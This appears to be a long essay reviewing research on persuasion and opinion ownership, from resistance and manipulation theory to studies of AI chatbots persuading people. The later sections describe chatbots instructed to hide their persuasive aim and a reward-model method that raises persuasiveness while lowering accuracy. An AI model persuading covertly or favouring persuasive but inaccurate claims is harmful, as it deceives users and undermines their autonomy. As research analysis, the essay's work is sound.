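People who resist an attack may also become harder to persuade the next time. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty studied this in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002). They asked students to argue against a message that opposed the students' own views. The students all resisted much the same message, but some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. Only those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original attitude.

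The explanation is that people draw conclusions from their own resistance. A person has some reason to think her opinion is right if it survives what she takes to be the best case against it, but very little if it survives a weak one. Tormala and Petty (2004) found that resisting an attack made people more certain mainly when they had thought carefully about it. Someone who ignores an attack has no impressive resistance to draw conclusions from. Tormala and Petty measured how much people thought rather than manipulating it, by asking them in one study and through need for cognition in another.

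However, Tormala, Joshua Clarkson and Petty reported in 2006 that people who felt they had argued badly could become less certain of their attitude, even when the attitude itself had not moved. A study that measures only attitudes would not detect this loss of certainty. Suppose Colin's neighbour says that the charge will ruin local shops, and Colin can reply only that he doesn't care about shops. He may still answer 70 when the pollster calls but be less confident, and a second objection may then succeed where the first seemed to fail.

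A failed attempt to correct a mistaken opinion may therefore be worse than no attempt. But the students' certainty rose because of what they believed about the message, since its arguments did not differ. If Ruth hears a silly objection to the charge from someone she takes for its leading opponent, she may become much surer of her view without learning anything about traffic. People can also gain this confidence by arguing against a correct objection, if they are pleased with their reply.

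### Answering a feeling with facts

In *The Interplay of Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation and Change* (1990), Kari Edwards tested whether the way an attitude forms affects which kind of counterargument changes it. She gave people a new attitude by either evoking a feeling first or presenting information first, and then tried to change it with an emotional or a factual attack. Attitudes that began with feeling changed more in response to the emotional attack, while those that began with information changed about equally in response to either.

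Leandre Fabrigar and Petty returned to the question in 1999 with more comparable materials. One experiment used only written texts about the lemphur, an invented animal that Rocklage and Luttrell later borrowed. They found that emotional attacks had a greater advantage over factual ones when the original attitude was emotional, a pattern called matching. If it holds outside the laboratory, statistics about congestion may do little to change Ruth's mind, but a story about a night nurse who cannot afford the charge might change it.

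Other researchers have argued the reverse. Cameron (1998), in *The Suasory Effect of Affective and Cognitive Messages*, contrasts matching with the "mismatch hypothesis" that people yield more to arguments of a different type from those their attitude is based on. Murray and Karen Millar had reported evidence for mismatch in 1990. They reasoned that people find an attack on the basis of their attitude more threatening, which makes them quicker to argue back. Someone who loves a drink for its taste, for example, may find it easier to dispute a claim that it is disgusting than a figure for its sugar content.

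The two sides studied different kinds of attitude, which may explain some of the conflict. Edwards, and Fabrigar and Petty, both created attitudes to things people had never encountered, while the Millars studied attitudes people already had. Millar (1992), in *Effects of Experience on Matched and Mismatched Arguments and Attitudes*, proposed that which type of argument works depends on experience. People who know a subject well should be better able to rebut arguments that match the basis of their attitude, so they should yield more to a mismatched message, while newcomers should yield more to a matched one. On this account, an emotional reply would work better on Ruth the week after the rally, but a factual one might work better after she had campaigned for the charge for a year.

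It is also hard to know what someone's opinion is based on. Lindenberger describes work by Ya Hui Michelle See, Petty and Fabrigar, who compared an indirect measure of how emotional people's attitudes were with how emotional people believed their attitudes to be. The two were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.06. Yet each separately predicted whether an emotional or a factual message would be more persuasive. If Ruth says she supports the charge because of the evidence, an opponent cannot infer that her feelings play no part. But her belief that she relies on evidence may itself make her more willing to listen to evidence.

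Rational rebuttal may still have some effect against an emotional appeal. The matching studies compared average amounts of change, and a less effective message can still change some opinions. Facts can also remove the reason for connecting a feeling with an issue. If Ruth learned that damp in the child's bedroom had caused the asthma, she might feel just as sorry for the child but no longer connect the feeling with traffic. A table of average journey times would leave that connection intact. The best factual reply probably addresses whatever the feeling is about, though the matching experiments did not test this.

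Opinions changed by an emotional approach can withstand counterargument too. The doorstep conversations in Florida, in which voters recalled being judged for being different, also increased support for a law against discrimination, and Broockman and Kalla found that this increase survived when they showed voters counterarguments. The voters may well have thought hard, but about their own experience rather than how to refute objections to the law.

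### Arguments that arrive weeks apart

In politics, the reply to a message may come days or weeks later. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied the effect of this delay in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), using arguments for and against policies such as the Patriot Act, the American security law of 2001. When people received opposing arguments at the same time, the effects cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people were influenced more by the more recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had decayed.

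A hypothetical example shows how much the delay between two opposing messages can matter. Suppose each message moves opinion by 10 points, and 30% of that effect remains after three weeks. People who read both on the same day end up where they started. People who read them three weeks apart have only 3 points of the first effect left when the second message moves them 10 points the other way, so they end up 7 points on its side. This happens even though the second message contains no better argument and refutes nothing in the first. A researcher who interviewed only these people might conclude that the first message produced opinions with little resistance to counterargument, when most of its effect had already faded before they read the second. To tell the difference, she would need another group that read only the first message and was interviewed at the same time.

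Chong and Druckman found that not everyone followed the latest message. People who processed the information more deliberately had more stable attitudes and gave greater weight to what they had read earlier. Haugtvedt and Wegener found the same pattern with nuclear power, but Chong and Druckman's study used political arguments and covered a longer period. The pattern supports the claim that careful thought makes opinions more resistant, although part of the stability must come from the first message's effect fading less.

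Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that the effects of factual messages can weaken both with time and under counterargument. In *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), they randomly assigned Americans to different sequences of articles in a four-wave survey experiment, and 2,898 people completed the final wave. Articles about climate science immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, including among Republicans and people who denied that humans cause climate change. The improvement then faded with time. Opinion articles by climate sceptics reduced it further, but news about the conflict between the parties over climate change did not.

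The science articles were accurate and full of facts, so giving evidence does not guarantee that a text will have durable effects. Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for this, since many participants may have skimmed the evidence. Even careful readers may have learned only what scientists believe, and not what is wrong with the usual objections, which would leave them in the same position as McGuire's students after reading a supportive defence.

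### Resistance and good reasons

Resistance to counterargument is sometimes a sign that a person has good grounds for an opinion. Suppose two people each estimate that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, one after seeing 7 heads in 10 tosses and the other after seeing 700 in 1,000. They then watch 10 more tosses together, and only 3 are heads. If each uses the overall proportion, the first lowers her estimate to 50% (10 heads in 20 tosses), while the second stays at about 70% (703 in 1,010). He has good reason to move less, because the new tosses are a small part of his evidence. Colin may likewise be entitled to hold firm about the car charge if he has read ten good studies and his neighbour has read one.

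But a person who only imagined the thousand tosses would be just as firm, and biased thought can strengthen an opinion as well as sound thought can. The nuclear power experiment shows this fault in careful readers. The two cases were equally strong, so a fair-minded reader should reach the same conclusion in either order. For people with a stake, the case they read first had more influence, so their greater resistance to the second message was a bias. People without a stake were no fairer, as they favoured the case they read last.

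A better measure of whether people respond to reasons would compare their reactions to strong and weak objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Colin's support for the charge falls by 2 points after a weak objection and by 20 after a strong one. Support from the owner of a bicycle shop near the city centre falls by 2 points after either, and Ruth's falls by 15 after either if the speaker is likeable. The shop owner is the most resistant on average, but only Colin distinguishes between the objections. A study that used only weak objections would find Colin and the shop owner equally resistant. Wegener and colleagues recommend varying argument quality in studies of resistance, for the related purpose of finding out whether people resisted thoughtfully. Researchers would have to judge quality by something other than how favourably readers react, or they would again be measuring persuasiveness.

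Inoculation can likewise protect a mistaken belief, because it works as long as people find the refutations convincing. One of the four truisms that McGuire wrote refutations to defend was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this, but a student who had practised answering objections to it in 1961 would have been better able to keep believing it.

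## When a changed opinion is a person's own

Researchers can measure persistence and resistance by asking people for their opinion a second time, but to measure ownership they first need to define it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several tests, which lead to different conclusions about Ruth and Colin. By most of these tests, Ruth's support for the car charge could be as authentic, or as much her own, as Colin's, and by one it could be more so.

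### Agreeing in public and agreeing in private

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman first studied the difference between expressing an opinion and holding it. In his doctoral research, which he describes in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006), he played schoolchildren a talk about comic books that contradicted their views, then asked them to write essays giving their own opinions. He pressed some children to support the speaker and offered them an attractive reward for doing so, while leaving others much freer to choose. The children under pressure agreed with the speaker more in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer children had changed their attitudes more.

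Kelman soon found the division into public and private agreement too simple. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" seemed to believe what they said, so they were not just conforming. Yet their new beliefs had not become part of their values and depended heavily on other people's support. He therefore distinguished three processes. In compliance, people go along with someone to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they adopt an opinion because it belongs to a relationship that helps define who they are, such as membership of a group or admiration for someone they want to resemble. In internalisation, they accept the opinion because it fits their own values.

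The three processes should produce opinions that people express under different conditions. People should express an opinion that comes from compliance only when the person who influenced them can find out about it, and one that comes from identification only when they have the relationship in mind. They should express an internalised opinion whenever the relevant values are at stake.

Kelman tested this in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958). Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to have power over things the students wanted, another was attractive, another was credible, and the last had none of these advantages. The students then answered three questionnaires. The speaker was on their minds during the first two, but would be able to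 see their answers only to the first. The powerful speaker's influence depended on the students expecting their answers to be seen. The attractive speaker's influence depended only on the students having the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's influence depended on neither.

In a 1960 experiment, Kelman varied the message instead of the speaker. Everyone heard a case for a new programme of science education. One version added that groups the listeners admired supported the programme and groups they disliked opposed it. Another explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, a value that mattered to them. Among those who heard the second version, attitudes depended less on having the speaker in mind. These attitudes were also more flexible and complex, and carried over more readily to other issues.

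If Ruth tells the pollster 70 because her friends from the rally are listening, she is complying. If she says it because she wants to be like the speaker, she has identified with him, and her support may not show when someone asks her about parking. Colin's support looks internalised, since he worked out how the charge would affect things he cares about. But Ruth may have internalised hers too, because Kelman counts an opinion as fitting a person's values if it feels continuous with her idea of herself, even if she has not worked out whether it serves her ends.

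This does not match Petty and Cacioppo's two routes, as Kelman notes of such models in general. The credible speaker produced the most independent opinions, yet credibility is a standard example of a cue for an audience that does little thinking. Kelman's experiment also leaves out the speaker's honesty, which matters for ownership. If the credible speaker had been lying, the students would presumably have given the same answers to all three questionnaires. Their opinions would have been independent of the speaker's presence, even though they resulted from deception.

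### Endorsing an opinion and its history

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a test that depends only on the person's present state of mind. Frankfurt was writing about desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving not to move him to act. If it does, he can say with some justice that a force other than his own will moved him. Another addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. The two addicts differ in their higher-order attitudes, meaning their attitudes to their own attitudes.

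We can extend Frankfurt's test to opinions by asking Ruth whether she is content to be someone who supports the charge for the reasons she does. She might say yes, because she thinks people should sometimes let a good speaker carry them along. Or she might be embarrassed, like someone who keeps humming an advertising jingle. Colin would probably endorse his opinion, but he might wish he cared less about traffic figures and more about his neighbours. So the test favours argument over surface appeal only in that people may be more willing to endorse opinions they have argued themselves into.

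Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so it is unclear why it should be more the person's own than any other. The person may also have acquired it from somebody else. Frankfurt accepted that endorsing a desire makes it a person's own, however the person came to endorse it, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known case against this view. Ann is a hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to the subject over many years. Beth is just as talented but values other things as well, and works less. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth wakes up eager to work, looks over her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly. Ann and Beth now give the same answers to any question about their present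 attitudes, yet only Ann's devotion seems to be her own. Mele explains the difference by arguing that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values that she cannot in practice get rid of.

The case shows that the history of an attitude matters, but it does little to support the claim that Ruth's opinion is not her own. She chose to go to the rally, could have left, and can still drop her support if she hears something that puts her off. The speaker's charm may have influenced her more than she noticed, but that is very different from having her values replaced overnight.

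John Christman proposed a less drastic historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and the process must not have damaged her ability to reflect. Without these conditions, indoctrinated desires could pass the test if the indoctrinator had also taught his pupils to approve of indoctrination.

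Suppose Ruth learns that the rally's organisers had tried out the jokes on other audiences, put their keenest supporters in the front rows and timed the music to follow the applause. She might shrug and say that all rallies are like that, or she might feel cheated and no longer trust her enthusiasm. Her change of opinion is authentic by Christman's test in the first case but not in the second, although the rally was the same. The test could also go either way for Colin if he learned that the article's publisher had added the tables because it had found that readers like him believe any article with a table in it.

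Such a discovery can also change the basis of the opinion. If Ruth feels cheated, reads up on the charge and decides that she supports it after all, her opinion is now her own even though the original change was not. Any claim that an opinion is a person's own should therefore specify when. If researchers ask people a year later whether they stand by an opinion, some may say yes because of reasons they acquired in the meantime.

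John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) comes closest to supporting the traditional preference for argument. Mill thought that a person should know the grounds of his opinion and the case against it. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He thought a person must hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, not just from his own teachers, who will present them along with refutations.

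Ruth fails this test, since she could not repeat much of the argument on her own side. Colin does better, but he raised and dismissed the objection about shift workers himself, without putting it to a nurse who would have to pay the charge. Mill estimated that 99 in 100 educated people were in this position, including people who could argue fluently for their views. So if his standard denies Ruth ownership of her opinion, it also denies nearly everyone ownership of theirs. Mill's demand is also probably not a test of ownership, since someone who has never listened to the other side may hold opinions that are ignorant but still clearly his own.

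### Three accounts of manipulation

Another approach is to ask whether somebody manipulated the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions of manipulation by whether they treat it as trickery, pressure, or influence that bypasses reason. Each of these is a different way the rally might have gone wrong.

The most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but this is hard to make precise. If it means that an influence works without any deliberation, the clear examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popular culture imagines them. Guilt trips, flattery and exaggeration would not count, because their targets still deliberate, and nobody would have manipulated Ruth. If it means using any influence other than reasons, nearly every speaker manipulates every audience. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview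 would also count, because they are trying to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, yet few people would call that manipulation.

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as getting someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of account, the trickery account, the most influential, though it rejects it. The account separates good emotional appeals from bad ones. If traffic caused the asthma of the child the speaker described, pity and anger are reasonable responses. If the speaker knew that damp was the cause, he was tricking his listeners, even if everything he said about the child's suffering was true.

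A factual article can also be manipulative on this account. Suppose everything Colin read was accurate, but the writer dwelt on bus fares to keep readers from noticing the council's plan to cut the night buses. Colin's attention would then have fallen short of its ideal, however carefully he checked the figures. Philosophers disagree about whose standard matters. In Noggle's early version, the manipulator has to regard the belief or emotion as faulty, so a speaker who sincerely spreads a false statistic is not manipulating anyone. Others say the fault must be real, whatever the manipulator thinks.

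Defining manipulation as trickery does not seem to cover nagging, peer pressure or charm. If Ruth cheered because everyone around her was cheering and she did not want to stand out, she may have had no false beliefs. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation consists of either trickery or pressure. Noggle more recently tried to unite the two by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. In his view, a person who gives in to manipulative pressure makes the mistake of acting against her own better judgement.

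Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one case, friends parade excellent martinis in front of her until she has one. In another, other friends who know that she worries about her weight secretly plan to keep her sober. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that only the second friends manipulated her, although they led her to a decision that she considers better. She knew what the first friends were doing and could take it into account, but she did not know that the second friends were influencing her decision.

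Under this test, Ruth has the stronger claim to her opinion. Everybody at a rally knows what the speaker wants. But if a campaign for the charge had secretly placed the article in Colin's newspaper because it knew he trusted figures, his opinion would be the product of manipulation, even if the figures were right and he had checked them. Susser and colleagues accept this kind of result. They judge an influence by whether it appeals to a person's conscious decision-making, and they allow that someone can be irrational without being manipulated, or manipulated without being irrational.

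They may be wrong about the martini case. The articles gave the drinker a reason she already cared about, and she weighed it as she would have if she had come across it by chance. When she finds out, she might be annoyed with her friends but still glad of the decision. Perhaps her friends wronged her by going behind her back, but the decision was hers. Hidden influence undermines ownership more when knowing the hidden fact would have changed how the person weighed what she read. Colin, for example, would have checked what the article left out, as well as its figures, if he had known who placed it.

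Critics of the hidden-influence account also point to nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, because people who don't know what someone wants from them may not think to resist. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the intention behind it.

Many of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions, so they are hard to apply to automated systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website's content and keeps whichever ones increase a chosen behaviour, such as voting for a candidate. The algorithm could arrive at methods that nobody intended or foresaw, but that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Michael Klenk responds by defining manipulation as influence by someone who does not care whether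 the method shows people reasons. Another response is to hold the designers responsible for failing to take care. Christman's test avoids the problem, because Ruth can reject the process that changed her mind whether or not anyone intended it.

### Trust, upbringing and feeling

Any test of whether an opinion is a person's own has to allow for how little people find out for themselves. Colin did not count the cars himself, so he presumably checked the article's figures against other people's. He learned from his parents to care about fairness to shift workers, long before he could have evaluated the idea. Mill remarked that the causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. He meant this as a warning against overconfidence, but it also applies to his own readers and their respect for open debate.

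Susser and colleagues address this by adopting Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author" of his life. Nobody is free of influence, so the most one can ask is that people treat their own reasons as the ones that count. This seems right, but it leaves open how much authorship is enough. One reasonable requirement is that a person's trust respond to evidence about whoever she trusts. If Ruth supports the charge because a transport economist does, but would reconsider on learning that the economist owns shares in the company that makes the cameras, her opinion depends on someone else's judgement but she still controls it. If nothing she could learn about the economist would make her reconsider, she has given up that control.

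The suspicion of emotion is also open to challenge. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle lists the audience's emotions among the legitimate means of persuasion and devotes much of the second book to them, although he begins the work by complaining that speakers who work on a jury's feelings are bending a ruler before using it. He describes pity as pain at an apparent misfortune that someone does not deserve, and that might happen to oneself or one's friends. A person who feels pity therefore holds several beliefs, and a critic can ask whether they are true. Aristotle also observes that fear makes people deliberate, which nobody does about something hopeless. An emotional speech may therefore start a listener thinking.

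Martha Nussbaum develops a similar view in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are judgements that something beyond a person's control matters to her flourishing. In her main example, grief at a mother's death includes recognizing how much the mother mattered. If Nussbaum is right, people can learn from a feeling what they value when their explicit reasons don't show it. Ruth may have thought of the car charge as a dull question about traffic until the speech made her angry about the child by the ring road. Her anger could be evidence that she cares more about children's health than about convenient parking. In that case, her new opinion fits her values better than the old one did, and she would have good grounds to endorse it.

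Emotions can also be mistaken, as Nussbaum accepts, and a skilled speaker can make people angry at the wrong target. So an emotional appeal does not necessarily respect its audience just because feelings contain judgements. One has to examine what the feeling is about and whether it fits the facts, much as one would an argument.

Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation does not usually take away a person's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, a manipulator typically relies on the target to make her own choice, so he has not deprived her of the ability to choose. Second, a rational and autonomous person would not reject all such influence. People who fall in love, for example, often charm each other, hide their faults and create a little suspense, and few of them would want a courtship without any of it.

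One can reply to the first part that autonomy is more than the ability to choose. Someone who wants cleaner air and supports a useless policy because of a false claim has made a choice, but she has become less able to get what she wants. A defender of autonomy can answer the second part by saying that the charm people welcome in courtship is not the wrongful kind of manipulation. But if that is true, some non-rational influence is compatible with autonomy, so critics of the rally have to show what was wrong with this particular influence, not just that the speaker was charming.

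Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a campaign that might contact them on an issue they considered important. The researchers varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or a chatbot would make contact. People in both countries considered openly persuasive contact less acceptable than informative contact and more threatening to their autonomy, and they judged contact by AI more harshly than contact by a human. This is some evidence against the idea that people are comfortable being targets of persuasion. But respondents were reacting to a description, while Buss's claim is about what an autonomous person would reject on reflection. If both campaigns wanted votes, the openly persuasive one was also more honest, so a feeling of threat is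 a poor guide to who is being manipulated.

### Lasting opinions and authentic ones

None of these tests makes ownership depend on how long an opinion lasts. The woman who grew up in a closed sect has sincerely believed its doctrines for seventy years, but that does not show that they are her own. She endorses them, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She can answer objections only as her elders presented them, which Mill thought insufficient. She fails Christman's test if her upbringing damaged her ability to reflect on it. Mele's test is harder to apply, because a small child has few capacities to bypass, and ordinary parents also instil values before their children can assess them. Perhaps the relevant difference is that ordinary parents leave a child able to revise those values later.

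Kelman's theory helps explain how such a belief can last. An opinion that depends on a relationship survives as long as the relationship does, and a sect maintains its members' relationships by keeping them together and outsiders away. Even compliance can last for decades under a government that watches its citizens. Either kind of opinion might disappear quickly if the members moved away or the government fell.

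An opinion can also be authentic but brief. If an economist changed Colin's mind about the charge within days, his earlier support for it would still have been his own by Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, provided that he accepted how he had formed it. People can forget authentic opinions too. Someone might read closely about a referendum in a foreign country, form a view of her own, and forget it by the following spring because nothing reminded her of it.

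Ownership and persistence could nevertheless be connected on average. In Kelman's account, an internalised opinion appears unprompted whenever the relevant values come up, which should help it last. But it also changes when the person sees a better way to serve those values. Which effect is stronger will depend on the surroundings. Where everyone repeats the same doctrine, beliefs that people never examined may outlast all others. Where there is lively debate and new evidence, the most thoughtful people may change their minds most often. A retention share is therefore not even a rough measure of authenticity unless one knows what people heard in the meantime.

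### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

The disclosure test, in which people learn how their opinion came about and say whether they stand by it, is the easiest to turn into an experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, did something close to this in late July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive in earlier work. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

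One group received no notice about the chatbot. Before the conversation, a second group saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout. A third group saw the same card with an added warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The warning also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions and was instructed to conceal its purpose. The chatbot behaved the same way towards everyone, because its server had no information about which card, if any, a person had seen.

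| What people saw | Average change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| Notice that it was an AI | 13.1 |
| Notice that it was an AI, its aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

The simple AI notice made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is unsurprising, since at least 98% of each group, including the one that saw no notice, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The fuller notice reduced the change by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). People who saw it also reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

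Every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so there is no control group to serve as a baseline, and the true share of the effect that survived disclosure may differ a little from half. This does not affect the comparison between the groups. The effect of disclosure may also vary by topic, since disclosure did not detectably weaken a chatbot's influence in a study of conspiracy beliefs.

The results bear on the hidden-influence account because much of the chatbot's effect depended on people not having a plain statement of its aim and methods, even though the survey had told all of them that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. Yet people who had read the full notice still moved by about 6 points. That remaining change has a good claim to be authentic by Susser and colleagues' standard, because those people knew what the chatbot was doing and could allow for it. It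 does not have a good claim by Mill's standard, since they heard one side from a skilled advocate and may have heard nothing from the other.

The lost 6.8 points are harder to interpret. Some people may have reasoned that a chatbot with orders to hide its purpose would also be selective with its evidence, and discounted what it told them. Others may have disliked being a target and dismissed good evidence that they would have accepted from a friend. Both reactions would lower the average, even though the notice would have helped the first group think better and made the second think worse. Asking people how much they argued back does not distinguish the two reactions. An experiment could do so by having the chatbot make both true and false claims and checking whether the notice made people reject mainly the false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that their notice disclosed the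 aim, the method and the concealment together, so they cannot tell which mattered.

The timing of the notice is a larger obstacle to treating the experiment as a test of ownership. Christman asks whether a person who has already changed her mind would reject the process on learning about it. In the experiment, the notice came before the conversation, so it served as a warning. It changed how people listened, and the third group never formed the opinion they would have formed without it. The averages also do not show how many people would have rejected the influence. Everyone might have moved half as far, or half of the people might have ignored the chatbot completely while the rest moved as far as before.

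To apply the test properly, researchers would have to let people talk to the chatbot, record their new opinions, tell a random half of them how it had worked, and then ask everyone again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all their participants that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, but only at the end of the survey, after the last measurement of opinion. Even another measurement could be hard to interpret. In the experiment on false stories about companies, people's beliefs still reflected information they had just learned was irrelevant. Someone might likewise reject the way a chatbot had influenced her and still rate the policy 10 points higher than before. Researchers would therefore have to ask separately what people's opinion now is and whether they accept how it changed.

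## What makes AI-written persuasion work

Researchers who want a persuasive chatbot usually tell it to use facts. The chatbot in the British disclosure experiment was told to do this, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI persuaders similar instructions for political topics because earlier work had found this strategy the most effective. So it is unclear whether persuasive AI text relies on surface appeal at all. The answer depends partly on how a long series of factual claims affects the reader.

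### Eight ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. Six of them each told it to use a single strategy: present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that other people agree, draw out the person's views before arguing (as the doorstep canvassers did), or argue as British politicians do in parliamentary debates. The seventh described all these strategies and let the model choose. The eighth told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

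The models moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 with that basic instruction, and by 10.6 points, or 27% more, when told to use facts and evidence. The next best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, while instructions to make moral appeals or draw out people's views did worse than the basic one. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added about 0.4 points.

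The researchers then measured each conversation's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it contained. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99), partly because the researchers compared only eight instructions. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness produced by all the models, training methods and instructions in the experiments. For commercial models such as GPT-4o, it accounted for 75%.

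This is evidence against the idea that AI persuades mainly through emotion or rapport. It does not show that facts persuade better than stories in general, because a chatbot, unlike Kalla and Broockman's canvassers, has no personal experiences to recount.

The advantage of facts may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use facts on seven mostly newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Overall, it was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side of an issue by 20 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11 with the instruction to use facts. Claude and Grok seemed to do slightly better with facts, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

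Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Using sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's opinions changed. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, were associated with the largest changes. But a chatbot may suggest a petition mainly to people who already seem convinced, so this association doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded them.

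### How a reward model chooses a reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also tested post-training, the training a model receives after learning from a large body of general text. Two versions of GPT-4o, identical except for their developer's post-training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only 1.6 points.

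They then tried two methods of their own for making models more persuasive. One trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and had no detectable effect on persuasion. The other used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with those people's opinions before and after.
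2. They train another copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to look at a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it will turn out to be.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies to the person's latest message.
4. The reward model predicts the result of sending each draft.
5. The system sends the draft with the highest prediction, waits for an answer, and returns to step 3.

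Suppose Ruth tells such a system that she worries about what the car charge will cost shift workers. The system writes three drafts. The first expresses sympathy, the second describes a nurse who now gets to work faster by bus, and the third lists four figures on exemptions and fares. If the reward model predicts that these will move her by 3, 5 and 8 points, the system sends her only the third, without checking whether its figures are right.

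The gain from choosing the draft with the highest predicted effect depends on how much the drafts differ and how good the predictions are. If the drafts are nearly identical, choosing adds almost nothing. If the drafts' real effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 drafts is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1 point and predictions that correlate 0.5 with the real effects, choosing this way would add about 0.8 points.

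This may explain why the method helped some models more than others. It added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open Llama models and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models, whose drafts may resemble each other more.

The reward model had no instruction to prefer facts, yet the replies it chose for the Llama models contained 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. This calculation is rough, because the 0.3 comes from comparing different instructions, but it suggests that the reward model also selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen claims, clearer explanations or a more appealing tone. The averages do not show which, so selecting replies for their immediate effect may favour surface appeal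 as well as information.

Researchers do not yet agree on which kinds of training make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts by models at different stages of training. Training on examples of persuasive writing increased attitude change (d = 0.30), unlike in the larger study. A further stage, which trained the model to favor the more persuasive of two texts, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). This may not conflict with the reward model result, because the further stage changed the model itself, whereas the reward model chose among finished drafts.

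### More claims, more errors

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and rated 81% as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing the Llama models' replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

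The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. Such a system would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A typical person would therefore read about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

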